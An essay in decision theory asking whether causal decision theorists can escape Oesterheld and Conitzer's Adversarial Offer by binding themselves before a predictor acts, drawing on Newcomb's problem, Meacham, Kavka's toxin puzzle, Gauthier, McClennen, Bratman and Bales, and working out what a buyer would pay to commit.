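# Committing before the prediction: can causal decision theorists avoid adversarial offers by binding themselves?

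## The offer, the predictor and the causal agent's reasoning

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will result from her choice. On most versions, she should perform the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the act's possible outcomes would be (their "utilities"), weighted by their probabilities. The disagreement is over which probabilities to use. On causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. On evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act whose performance would lead her to expect the best outcome, whether or not the act would cause that outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish the two.

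Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory recommend the same act in most decisions. A student who revises for an exam, for example, makes a pass more likely and also gives herself evidence that she will pass. The theories can disagree when an act is evidence of something it cannot influence, and the easiest way to construct such a case is to suppose that somebody has already predicted the act. Critics of CDT have used predictors to object on practical grounds that a seller who can foresee what a causal decision theorist will do can make her offers on which she expects to gain but loses on average. One reply is that, with enough warning, she would have committed herself to refusing the offers. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the details of the offer and on what she could have done and when.

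### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor has already guessed which she will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

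An evidential decision theorist evaluates each act by the utility she should expect on learning that she had performed it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this quantity as E(U | A = a), the average utility among cases in which the agent does a. She takes only the opaque box, because the predictor has probably foreseen whichever choice she makes. She can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if she takes that box alone, and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 if she takes both.

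A causal decision theorist judges each act by what it would bring about. Sjölander writes this as E(U(a)), the average utility that would result if an outside intervention set her act to a and changed nothing that does not causally depend on the act. The prediction has already been made, so the intervention does not change it. If she assigns probability q to the million being in the opaque box, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both.

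Agents who reason causally tend to leave with $1,000 and agents who reason evidentially with $1,000,000, but this has not settled the debate. Causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality, and that an agent who finds the opaque box empty could not have filled it by choosing differently. It also matters that the two-boxer gains $1,000 rather than losing money. She would refuse to pay an entry fee of more than $1,000, since she can work out that the opaque box will be empty.

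### The Adversarial Offer

Critics therefore wanted a case in which the causal decision theorist hands over money she could have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) presents one, called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. The day before, the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. Buyer and seller agree that his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all the rules. She cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally.

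Her net gain depends on her choice and on the prediction as follows.

| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better in every column, so the causal decision theorist need not know how likely each prediction is. Here no row is best throughout, and she has to consult her probabilities. Let p₁ be her probability that the seller predicted box 1, p₂ that he predicted box 2, and p₀ that he predicted no purchase. These are the only possibilities, so

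p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1.

Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, which gives it a probability of p₀ + p₂ of being full. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. Add the two together:

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1.

Two numbers that sum to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2. At least one box, therefore, is full with probability 1/2 or more by her own lights, and buying that box looks worth at least

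1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Her expected gain from the better box is lowest, at fifty cents, when she is certain that the seller predicted a purchase and thinks he was equally likely to have predicted either box. If she thinks box 1 the more likely prediction, at 0.75 against 0.25, her expected gain from buying box 2 is $1.25. If she is certain that he predicted no purchase, she expects both boxes to be full and would gain $2 from either. Declining gains her nothing, so whatever she believes about the prediction, she expects to do better by buying one of the boxes. She buys because nothing she does now can change what the seller did yesterday.

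The seller does a different sum. Whichever box she buys, there is a probability of 0.75 that he foresaw it and left it empty. The box contains $3 only in the remaining quarter of cases, so her expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An onlooker who knew how accurate the seller's predictions were would say the same, and so would an evidential decision theorist in the buyer's place. She expects to lose 25 cents given that she buys either box. Declining has an expected payoff of zero, so she declines.

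Once the buyer who reasons causally has paid, she comes to agree with the seller about what the box is worth. Her purchase is evidence that the seller predicted it, so she now thinks the box is empty with probability 0.75 and worth 75 cents on average. She would gladly resell it for 80 cents. This change of mind does not in itself show that she is confused. Stalnaker (1980), in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis from the early days of CDT, observed that someone who has rationally taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem should then bet that the million is missing. In his view, this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds without changing whether the million was there.

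The causal agent does not have that consolation in the Adversarial Offer. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer still thinks afterwards that taking two boxes was better than taking one. But a buyer of box 1 now thinks box 2 is full with probability at least 0.75, and that she should have bought it or, failing that, nothing. Had she bought box 2, she would think the same of box 1. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, she can foresee this regret before she pays. If she finds herself about to decline instead, she has evidence that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes, in which case she should buy one. Decision theorists call an option "ratifiable" if it still looks best assuming one will take it, and none of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable.

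The seller can also profit with other prizes and with predictions only slightly better than chance. If he knows only that the buyer will take one of the two boxes, he can guess which by tossing a coin and be right half the time. Suppose he does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. Any prize above $2 makes at least one box look worth buying to the causal decision theorist, and any prize below $2/(1 − 2ε) leaves the seller with an average profit. At an accuracy of 55%, he could set the prize at $2.10. The causal decision theorist would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Predicting this well doesn't require superhuman ability. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds against people on the internet.

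A more important assumption is that the buyer has no randomising device whose result the seller cannot predict. If she could choose her box by a fair coin toss, the seller would be right about the box only half the time, and she would make 50 cents on average. But orthodox CDT gives her little reason to toss the coin, because tossing looks worse than buying the better-looking box, or no better than buying either if they look equally good. A seller who can see her toss a coin might also empty both boxes whenever she does so. Tossing would then cause her to lose money, which would give her a causal reason to avoid it, and the original argument for buying would apply again.

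### Causal theorists who would not buy

Some causal theorists deny that their theory recommends buying a box. The derivation above uses the buyer's probabilities from before she considers her own decision. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which any option she chooses must maximise expected utility at the time of choice. By then, her leaning towards a box is evidence that it is empty. On this version she cannot rationally settle on either box or on declining, and should remain undecided. She makes money on average if the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, but if he can, she has no stable state. Schwarz thinks it intuitively better in that case to buy nothing, though he could understand the view that there is no answer to what she rationally should do.

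Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, questions whether anyone could stage the offer. He argues that, in a related problem, an agent who reasons causally will reverse her tentative decision so many times that her final choice is in effect random, and that forbidding her to randomise therefore means forbidding her to use CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. It would have to deal with Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, in which the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. However much such a program vacillates, the seller can run a copy and see what it chooses. Denying that any such program really follows CDT seems a serious concession, since it would leave the theory with no advice for agents whom others can predict. The example is less of a problem for Schwarz's position, because he allows for a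 seller who foresees how the indecision ends.

### The commitment defence and its three times

The commitment defence does not need any of this. A causal theorist who uses it grants that her theory recommends buying a box once the boxes are on the table, and that buying loses money on average. She argues that, had she known of the offer in time, she would have paid to bind herself to declining before the seller made his prediction. In her view, the loss therefore reflects a missed opportunity to commit rather than a defect in the theory.

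To say whether an agent commits "in time", we need dates for the prediction and the offer. In an extended version of the case, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the seller predict on Sunday and make the offer on Tuesday. This gives three periods to distinguish: before the prediction, between the prediction and the offer, and after the offer.

Before the prediction, say on Saturday, the boxes are still empty and the seller hasn't decided what to put in them. Anything he can observe the buyer doing may affect his prediction, and so what he puts in the boxes. A commitment made on Saturday can therefore affect both her later conduct and the contents of the boxes. Even deliberating might affect the contents, since, as Neal notes of Newcomb's problem, deliberation before the prediction could causally influence it. To have any effect on the boxes, a commitment must come before the predictor last gathers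 information about the agent. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent first and predicts afterwards, so a contract she signed between the examination and the prediction would bind her without changing what the predictor puts in the boxes.

On Monday, after the prediction but before the offer, the money is already in place and she cannot move it, but she can still influence her own later choice. She might bind herself to decline, if she has the means, or pay the seller a fee never to make the offer (an opt-out). On Monday she also sees Tuesday's purchase much as an onlooker would, as something that a person like her will predictably do and that will cost her 25 cents on average.

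When she gets the offer on Tuesday, she can only buy or decline. She evaluates buying with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and at least one box looks worth 50 cents more than its price. She can therefore decline while following causal decision theory only if something earlier removed the option of buying or gave her a reason, or a resolve, not to buy.

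## Binding by device and binding by resolve

The commitment defence assumes that something the buyer does on Saturday can make her decline on Tuesday, when buying will look better to her. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways an agent might bind herself. She might have an extra act available that leads to the same outcome as carrying out her plan would. Or she might have no extra acts but unusual willpower, so that she always does what she planned to do. The first is binding by device, as when she signs an enforceable contract. The second is binding by resolve, as when she makes up her mind and later acts accordingly with every option still open. An agent who goes on following CDT needs a device, although the defence can sound as though it needs only resolve.

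### Binding by device

People often bind themselves by device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants to save for retirement but prefers to spend the money on a treat each time she could save it. She might join a scheme that takes contributions from her pay, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Spending the money then costs her more than the treat is worth. Odysseus went further by having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could listen to the Sirens without being able to follow them.

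The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could bind herself either by changing her payoffs or by removing her choice. She could sign a contract under which she forfeits $5 to a friend if she buys a box. No purchase can gain her more than $2, so on Tuesday she will expect to lose by buying, and CDT will recommend declining. Or she could give the friend all her money until Wednesday, which would leave her nothing to decide. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes the second, stricter kind of binding, in which an agent turns her future self into an automaton that executes the plan without making a decision. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents who knew about Newcomb's problem before the prediction would bind themselves to taking one box. They would then take one box without deciding to, since in his view nobody can rationally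 decide to.

Meacham defines binding by device more formally. A decision problem consists of an agent's credences (degrees of belief), her utilities and the acts available to her. A decision tree arranges the problems she might face in order, with a branch for each available act. A comprehensive strategy selects one act in every decision problem. The "binding closure" of a tree is the same tree with new acts added at every decision point, one for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act leads directly to the outcome she would have reached by following that strategy from there on. An agent can bind herself, in this sense, if her tree already contains these acts.

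In a small version of the Adversarial Offer, the buyer can do nothing but wait on Saturday, before the prediction. On Tuesday she can buy box 1, buy box 2 or decline. The binding closure gives her three new options on Saturday, one for each Tuesday choice, because strategies that agree about Tuesday have the same outcome. Meacham's trees show the actual outcome of each act, but averages are more useful here.

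| Saturday | Tuesday | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Buy box 1 | −$0.25 |
| Wait | Buy box 2 | −$0.25 |
| Wait | Decline | $0 |
| Bind herself to buying box 1 | Nothing left to decide | −$0.25 |
| Bind herself to buying box 2 | Nothing left to decide | −$0.25 |
| Bind herself to declining | Nothing left to decide | $0 |

On Saturday the buyer knows that if she waits, she will buy one of the boxes. Waiting is therefore worth −$0.25 to her, even though she could still decline later. Binding herself to decline is worth $0, and CDT recommends it because it would cause her to decline. The closure also adds binding acts on Tuesday, but these don't help because binding herself to decline then amounts to declining, which looks at least $0.50 worse to her than buying.

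Unlike Meacham's binding acts, real devices usually cost something. They may also change the prediction. If the buyer signed a public contract to buy box 1, the seller would know to leave that box empty, and the buyer would lose the whole dollar. A commitment to decline doesn't have this problem, because a buyer who declines gets $0 whatever the boxes contain.

Many devices also leave some later choices open. Meacham calls these "partially binding acts", which remove certain branches from the later tree and keep the rest. A contract that forbids the buyer to purchase either box removes two of Tuesday's three branches. Forbidding only box 1 would not be enough. If she expected to decline, she would think box 2 at least 75% likely to be full, so she would expect to gain at least $1.25 after the price and would want to buy it.

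### Why resolve is not enough

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that agents who follow standard decision theory do better in certain cases if they can bind themselves. Meacham draws on their discussion for what he calls the Binding Principle, the claim that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that the three must have meant binding by device, because their claim would be false if they meant binding by resolve.

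Even perfect willpower would gain a causal decision theorist nothing. If she plans to do what CDT recommends, she does what she would have done anyway. If she plans to do something CDT forbids, she cannot carry out the plan and remain a causal decision theorist. In the Adversarial Offer, CDT recommends against declining, whatever she believes about the boxes, so she will not carry out a plan to decline. At most, resolve could settle which box she buys when both look equally good, and that would only make her easier to predict.

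This argument is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether people can resolve to decline and then do so, as many no doubt could. But if CDT governs the choice on Tuesday, anyone who declines out of resolve has stopped following CDT by then. A causal theorist who says she would simply have made up her mind to refuse is relying on some other theory to make Tuesday's choice.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the literature, gives the strength of the temptation she would face. Suppose that on Tuesday she is confident of keeping to her resolve. The seller is right with probability 0.75, so she thinks it 75% likely that he predicted no purchase and put $3 in each box. If his errors are evenly split, there is a probability of 0.125 that he predicted box 1 and the same probability that he predicted box 2. Each box is empty only if he predicted that she would buy it, so each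 is full with probability 0.875. Buying either one looks worth

0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625.

Her confidence in her own resolve is what makes the purchase look so attractive. If she were instead certain that she would buy, with no idea which box, she would think each box full with probability 0.5625, and buying would look worth about 69 cents. More generally, if she assigns probability d to declining and divides the rest equally between the boxes, buying looks worth

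$0.6875 + $0.9375 × d.

The temptation is therefore strongest for the agent who least expects to give in.

If she does give in, she should not expect to receive $1.625. A seller who is right about buyers three times in four will usually have foreseen her change of mind, so she will lose 25 cents on average, like any other buyer. A bare intention to decline therefore fails. A good predictor foresees this, so her intention on Saturday to leave the boxes alone gives him no reason to fill them both.

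### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises the question of whether she could form the intention at all. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She is free to change her mind once she has the money.

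Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the billionaire pays for intending at midnight to drink the toxin, whether or not the agent drinks it. By the afternoon, the agent will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If she realises this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink. Nor can she plan to form the intention and then drop it, because someone who plans to change her mind does not have the intention. She could bind herself with a device, such as a legal agreement to give away all her assets unless she drinks. But the billionaire's contract forbids both such arrangements and hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, so she has to rely on resolve alone.

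Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. People cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit them, as they cannot believe something just because they would like to believe it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention to drink the toxin simply by making a decision.

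The buyer is in a similar position on Saturday. If she could sincerely intend to decline, and the seller went by her intention, he would fill both boxes and she could gain $2 by buying one after all. But knowing that she would buy undermines her intention to decline. If Kavka is right, a causal decision theorist who understands her own reasoning cannot form the plan that, on Meacham's argument, she would later fail to carry out.

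In one respect, the Adversarial Offer is harder for a causal decision theorist than the toxin puzzle. Someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin, and unexpectedly changed their mind the next day, would keep the million. The seller in the Adversarial Offer predicts what the buyer will do, so a sincere intention would not help her if she were going to abandon it.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman on keeping to a plan

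Some philosophers hold that resolve can be rational even when a different act would now serve the agent better. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare introduce the dispute through Michael Bratman's "linking principle", that an agent should not form an intention that she believes she should rationally revise when the time comes to act. An agent who accepts this principle might give up any plan that she expects to rank lower at that time, which the notes call "sophistication". Or she might keep the plan and deny that her ranking now should depend on her later ranking. The causal decision theorist is sophisticated in this sense, so she looks for a device to bind herself.

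Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for the alternative view with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help he will gain nothing by returning it. If he always does what will make his life go best from then on, he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will reciprocate, so he harvests alone.

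Gauthier thinks this farmer has mistaken his reasons, because he should compare whole courses of action. He cannot choose the course of giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, since giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier thinks this gives him sufficient reason to help when his neighbour's crops are ready.

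In a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Gauthier defends a commitment only if the agent expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment. MacIntosh (2013) lists a corresponding principle, that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects this to leave one worse off than never having formed it. The buyer meets both conditions, because without her resolve she would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, and with it she keeps her money. So on Gauthier's account, she could resolve on Saturday to decline and rationally decline on Tuesday.

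A causal theorist can agree that this comparison gives the buyer a reason to be committed, but deny that it gives her a reason to decline. By Tuesday she is no longer choosing between whole courses of action, and her resolve has already had whatever effect it will have on the prediction. If it led the seller to put money in both boxes, sticking to her plan now means passing up the chance to buy one.

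Gauthier finds it troubling that an agent who successfully acts on her reasons should expect to do worse than she might have done. The complaint is serious, but causal theorists have met it before in Newcomb's problem, and they can again answer that some situations reward people for being disposed to act irrationally. Gauthier concludes that, because people deliberate from changing points in time, no account of reasons can guarantee that successfully acting on them will make a person's life go as well as possible.

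Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice leads to a similar conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever deliberative procedure best serves her concerns. In the toxin puzzle, always choosing the best available act does worse than being willing to stick to plans that one did well to adopt. A resolute agent therefore plans to drink the toxin, receives the million and then drinks. Likewise, a resolute buyer facing the adversarial offer would decline both boxes.

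The causal theorist can reply that a procedure may be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. The encyclopedia recounts Derek Parfit's example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats can no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make his ravings afterwards rational.

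McClennen could object that a resolute agent, unlike the drugged man, understands what she is doing and why. But she also understands on Tuesday that buying looks $1.625 better than declining, and McClennen would have to maintain that this is not a good enough reason to buy. A causal theorist who agreed would have changed her theory of how to choose on Tuesday. Policy-CDT, a modified CDT that follows the policy one would have committed to at the start, is explicitly such a change and doesn't require a resolve on Saturday.

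Bratman's own account is less demanding. Planning helps people achieve complex goals, and he thinks they are under some rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. In his view, they should also consider how they will see things when the plan is complete. The worker who keeps spending her retirement contributions will come to regret it, so she should keep to her plan to save. The buyer cannot argue this way, because if she declines, she will think afterwards that she passed up an expected $1.625. She expects to regret either choice, so Bratman's "no-regret condition" does not favour declining. In more recent work he suggests that an agent in such a conflict may be under pressure to change her preferences, but the buyer's preference for more money over less is hardly the problem. A causal theorist can therefore accept what Bratman says about the worker without agreeing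 that it is rational to decline on Tuesday.

### A habit of not reconsidering

Another part of Bratman's work may be more useful to causal theorists. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises that people often keep to an intention without deliberating about whether to, because they have habits that govern when they reconsider. *Intentions and instability* (Bales 2018) uses this idea to defend CDT against a different objection.

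In his example, a woman called Lil can press a button that deactivates all androids, many of which are murderous. She is 99% confident that she is human, but she knows that only an android would be likely to press. Pressing would therefore be strong evidence that the button will kill her. Bales gives ridding the world of androids a value of 5 and her death a value of −100. Since her choice does not affect what she is, CDT appears to value pressing at

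0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−95) = 4,

against 0 for refraining, and so to recommend pressing.

Bales replies that CDT evaluates intentions rather than acts. An intention settles what a person does unless she reconsiders and revises it. If Lil intends to press, she becomes almost certain that she is an android. Because her life is at stake, she reconsiders, and CDT now recommends refraining. Once she intends to refrain, she does not reconsider again, so she does not press.

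This last step gives a CDT agent something like resolve. If Lil reconsidered again, she would think herself human, and CDT would favour pressing. She does not press because she does not reopen the question, and Bales holds that CDT does not apply to whether she reopens it, because reconsideration is normally a habit and not a decision. His view also suggests a way round Meacham's argument, since an agent who never reconsiders could carry out a plan that CDT would reject and still make no decision that violates CDT.

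Whether the buyer can take advantage of this depends on which habits are rational. Bales proposes a rule, STAKES, under which the agent should reconsider her intention if she thinks substantially more is at stake than she did when she formed it, and should not reconsider if she thinks substantially less is at stake. If she thinks the stakes are similar, either habit is rational.

Bales does not apply the rule to the Adversarial Offer, but it seems to require the buyer to reconsider her intention to decline. On Saturday, she expects that abandoning this intention would cost her 25 cents. On Tuesday, she expects that keeping to it would cost her $1.625. When she reconsiders, CDT will recommend buying. For Lil, by contrast, more was at stake when she formed the intention to refrain than afterwards.

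The buyer might appeal instead to another rule that Bales discusses, under which an agent should not reconsider an intention because of a change she anticipated when she formed it. The buyer did anticipate Tuesday's temptation. But Bales argues that when the two rules conflict, the stakes matter more. He imagines a young boy who has no interest in girls, learns why older boys are interested in them, and resolves never to date girls. The boy foresees that his feelings will change, yet when they do, it is clearly rational for him to reconsider.

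The comparison is inexact because the boy comes to want something new, while the buyer wants money throughout. A causal theorist could argue that foresight should therefore count for more in the buyer's case. She would need to defend this without appealing to the benefits of being resolute, or her argument would become a version of Gauthier's and McClennen's.

A causal decision theorist could also try to acquire a suitable habit, whether or not STAKES supports it. If she trained herself on Saturday never to think about a seller's offers, she might walk past him on Tuesday without making a decision. But the training would be an extra act that settles her later behaviour, so it would count as a device, as hypnosis would in Kavka's story. Meacham notes that one might likewise model an agent with an iron will as choosing an act that leads directly to her plan's outcome. The difference between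 device and resolve therefore depends on whether she still faces a choice on Tuesday in which CDT recommends buying, not on whether the means of commitment is in her head. If she does face that choice and still follows CDT, she will buy, however firmly she resolved not to.

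## What a causal agent would pay to commit, before and after the prediction

Suppose the buyer has a commitment device that works, such as the contract under which she forfeits $5 to a friend if she buys a box. She will pay up to the amount by which, by her own estimate, the behaviour it secures is better than what she would otherwise do. In the Adversarial Offer, that amount depends on which commitments are for sale and whether the seller has already made his prediction.

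Oesterheld and Conitzer give the two figures needed to work out what a causal decision theorist would pay to commit. Anyone who buys a box loses 25 cents on average, but when she chooses, the better-looking box appears to her to offer a gain of at least 50 cents. They do not price particular commitments, so the prices given here are calculated from their figures.

### Before the prediction

On Saturday, the buyer expects to lose $0.25 if she stays unbound, because she will go on to buy a box. If she binds herself to declining, she loses nothing. She will therefore pay up to $0.25 for a device that binds her.

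She could instead bind herself to buying box 1, but this would make the seller more likely to leave that box empty. The commitment is worth −$0.25 if he predicts bound buyers as accurately as others, and −$1 if he can read the contract. So even if someone offered her every possible commitment for free on Saturday, she would decline.

An evidential decision theorist would arrive at the same Saturday figures. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains when the two theories' evaluations agree "ex ante", meaning before the decision problem begins. They agree if they are made early enough that everything that depends on the agent's choice depends on it causally. This holds on Saturday as long as the seller bases his prediction on something she can still influence and not, for example, on her genes.

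The price generalises easily. Let a be the seller's accuracy, and let q be the probability, as she sees it on Saturday, that he will make the offer at all. An unbound buyer pays $1 and finds $3 with probability 1 − a, so her average result is

3(1 − a) − 1 = 2 − 3a.

A commitment to decline replaces this with zero, which saves her 3a − 2 whenever the offer comes. If she has to pay for the device in advance, whether or not the offer comes, the most she will pay is

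q(3a − 2), for a above 2/3.

| Seller's accuracy | Average result of buying | Most she would pay if the offer is certain | Most she would pay if the offer has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.025 |
| 0.9 | −$0.70 | $0.70 | $0.07 |
| 1 | −$1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |

If the seller's predictions are exactly 2/3 accurate, buyers break even and the commitment device is worthless. At 60% accuracy, a buyer gains 20 cents on average, so she would rather not commit. A less accurate seller can still make a profit by offering a smaller prize, which changes how much she would pay to commit. If the prize is Z dollars, the seller's accuracy is a, and the probability of the offer is q, she would pay at most q(1 − (1 − a)Z) dollars. For a seller who is right 55% of the time and offers $2.10, this is 5.5 cents when the offer is certain. This maximum always equals the profit the seller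 would expect to make from her if she didn't commit.

All of this assumes that she expects to buy if she stays unbound. Her willingness to pay depends on the theory she expects to follow on Tuesday, whichever theory she uses when she pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay to opt out. An agent who thought there was only a 50% chance that she would buy would pay half as much.

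A causal theorist who expects to do something other than buy will therefore pay a different amount to commit. If the seller could not foresee how her indecision would end, the undecided agent whom Schwarz defends would pay nothing to avoid the offer, and binding herself to decline would deprive her of a profit. The commitment defence works only if the buyer accepts the orthodox recommendation and can foresee on Saturday that she will act on it.

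### After the prediction

By Monday the money is in the boxes. The buyer's forecast of what she will do on Tuesday has not changed, so staying unbound is still worth −$0.25, and declining still yields $0. But binding herself to buy a box looks much better than it did on Saturday, because the commitment can no longer affect where the money is.

On Monday, the causal agent values committing to a box the same way she would value buying it on Tuesday, so committing to the better-looking box appears to be worth at least $0.50.

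The first row of the following table gives Oesterheld and Conitzer's figure for an unbound buyer. The other rows are derived.

| | Saturday, before the prediction | Monday, after the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stay unbound | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Bind herself to buying a box | −$0.25 or less | At least +$0.50 for the better-looking box |
| Bind herself to declining | $0 | $0 |
| Her choice if every commitment is available | Decline | Buy a box |
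| Most she would pay for that choice | $0.25 | At least $0.75 |
| Most she would pay if she can only bind herself to declining | $0.25 | $0.25 |

She pays $1 for one box either way, but she values a purchase she will make on Tuesday at −$0.25 and a purchase she commits to on Monday at $0.50 or more. Suppose she is certain that the seller predicted a purchase and thinks he was equally likely to have predicted either box. If she waits, she will buy one of them, and it will probably be the one he left empty. She treats her later choice as an uncertain fact about the world, correlated with where the money is. But if she binds herself to box 1 now, the binding is her present act, so under CDT she holds the contents fixed while she evaluates it, and box 1 has an even chance of being full.

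If she can choose any commitment on Monday, she therefore binds herself to buying. This does not protect her from the seller. She would choose the box using the same reasoning and beliefs as she would have on Tuesday, so if he can predict Tuesday's choice, he can probably predict Monday's about as well. If he is still right three times in four, she loses 25 cents on average, plus whatever she paid for the device.

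She could pay a good deal more than 25 cents to commit. Suppose someone charges her 50 cents on Monday for a device that can bind her to any of the three options. By her own calculation, she will at least break even if she uses it to buy a box, which is better than losing 25 cents by staying unbound. But she actually loses 75 cents on average, three times what she would have lost without the device. The more accurate the seller is, the more she would pay for the device, because buying unbound looks worse to her and buying bound does not. If the seller never errs, she would pay up to $1.50 for the device and then another dollar for an empty box.

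Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer who could commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday would avoid the sure loss of paying the opt-out fee. They are right, since declining on Tuesday leaves her better off than paying the fee. But a causal decision theorist who could commit to anything on Monday would commit to buying rather than declining, which avoids the sure loss but still loses money on average.

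If the device can only commit her to declining, she compares $0 with −$0.25 and will again pay up to 25 cents. The Monday price, though, is based on the assumption that the seller tried to predict what she would do if she were free to buy, not whether she would accept the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly assume that the seller does not try to predict whether she will take their $0.20 opt-out.

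Suppose instead that he filled the boxes according to what she would end up doing, taking into account whether she would accept the device. If she is about to accept it, she has evidence that he predicted no purchase and that both boxes are full. Staying free to buy one then looks better than binding herself, so she refuses. But if she is about to refuse, she expects to buy a box that he probably foresaw and left empty, so she wants the device. Her decision on Monday is now unstable, as her decision on Tuesday was, and she has no settled price for the device. This cannot happen on Saturday, because binding herself then would help to cause the prediction.

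### The contrast with Newcomb's problem

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem before the prediction should do so. A commitment to decline the Adversarial Offer is also worth something, but for a different reason.

Cooper and colleagues give figures for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would therefore pay up to $499,000 to bind herself to one-boxing. For a predictor of accuracy a, the ceiling is

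(2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The first term is what she gains by changing the prediction. At 75% accuracy, her commitment raises the probability that the million is in the opaque box from 0.25 to 0.75, which is worth $500,000. The second term is the $1,000 she gives up by leaving the transparent box. After the prediction, only the second term remains, so she would want at least $1,000 to make the same commitment.

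*Functional Decision Theory* compares an early commitment to one-box with a commitment that a causal decision theorist would never want. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. She would eagerly accept an early commitment to one-box, because it makes her more likely to get the million. But she would reject a commitment not to smoke, because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without making her any less likely to have the lesion.

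By this test, committing to decline the Adversarial Offer is good, because it causes her to keep her money. If she binds herself on Saturday, the seller will probably predict no purchase and put $3 in each box, but she gains nothing from those $6 because she can no longer buy either box. The commitment is worth 25 cents only because it stops a purchase that would have lost her that much on average. She would still save the 25 cents if what she signed had no effect on the seller's prediction, whereas in Newcomb's problem committing to take one box would then lose her $1,000.

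The date of the prediction therefore matters differently in the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, it determines whether a commitment to one-box is worth having. In the Adversarial Offer, declining yields $0 on both Saturday and Monday, whatever the seller predicted. The prediction changes only how the buyer values the other commitments. Once it has been made, she expects to profit from binding herself to a box, so she will commit to declining only if nobody offers her that alternative.

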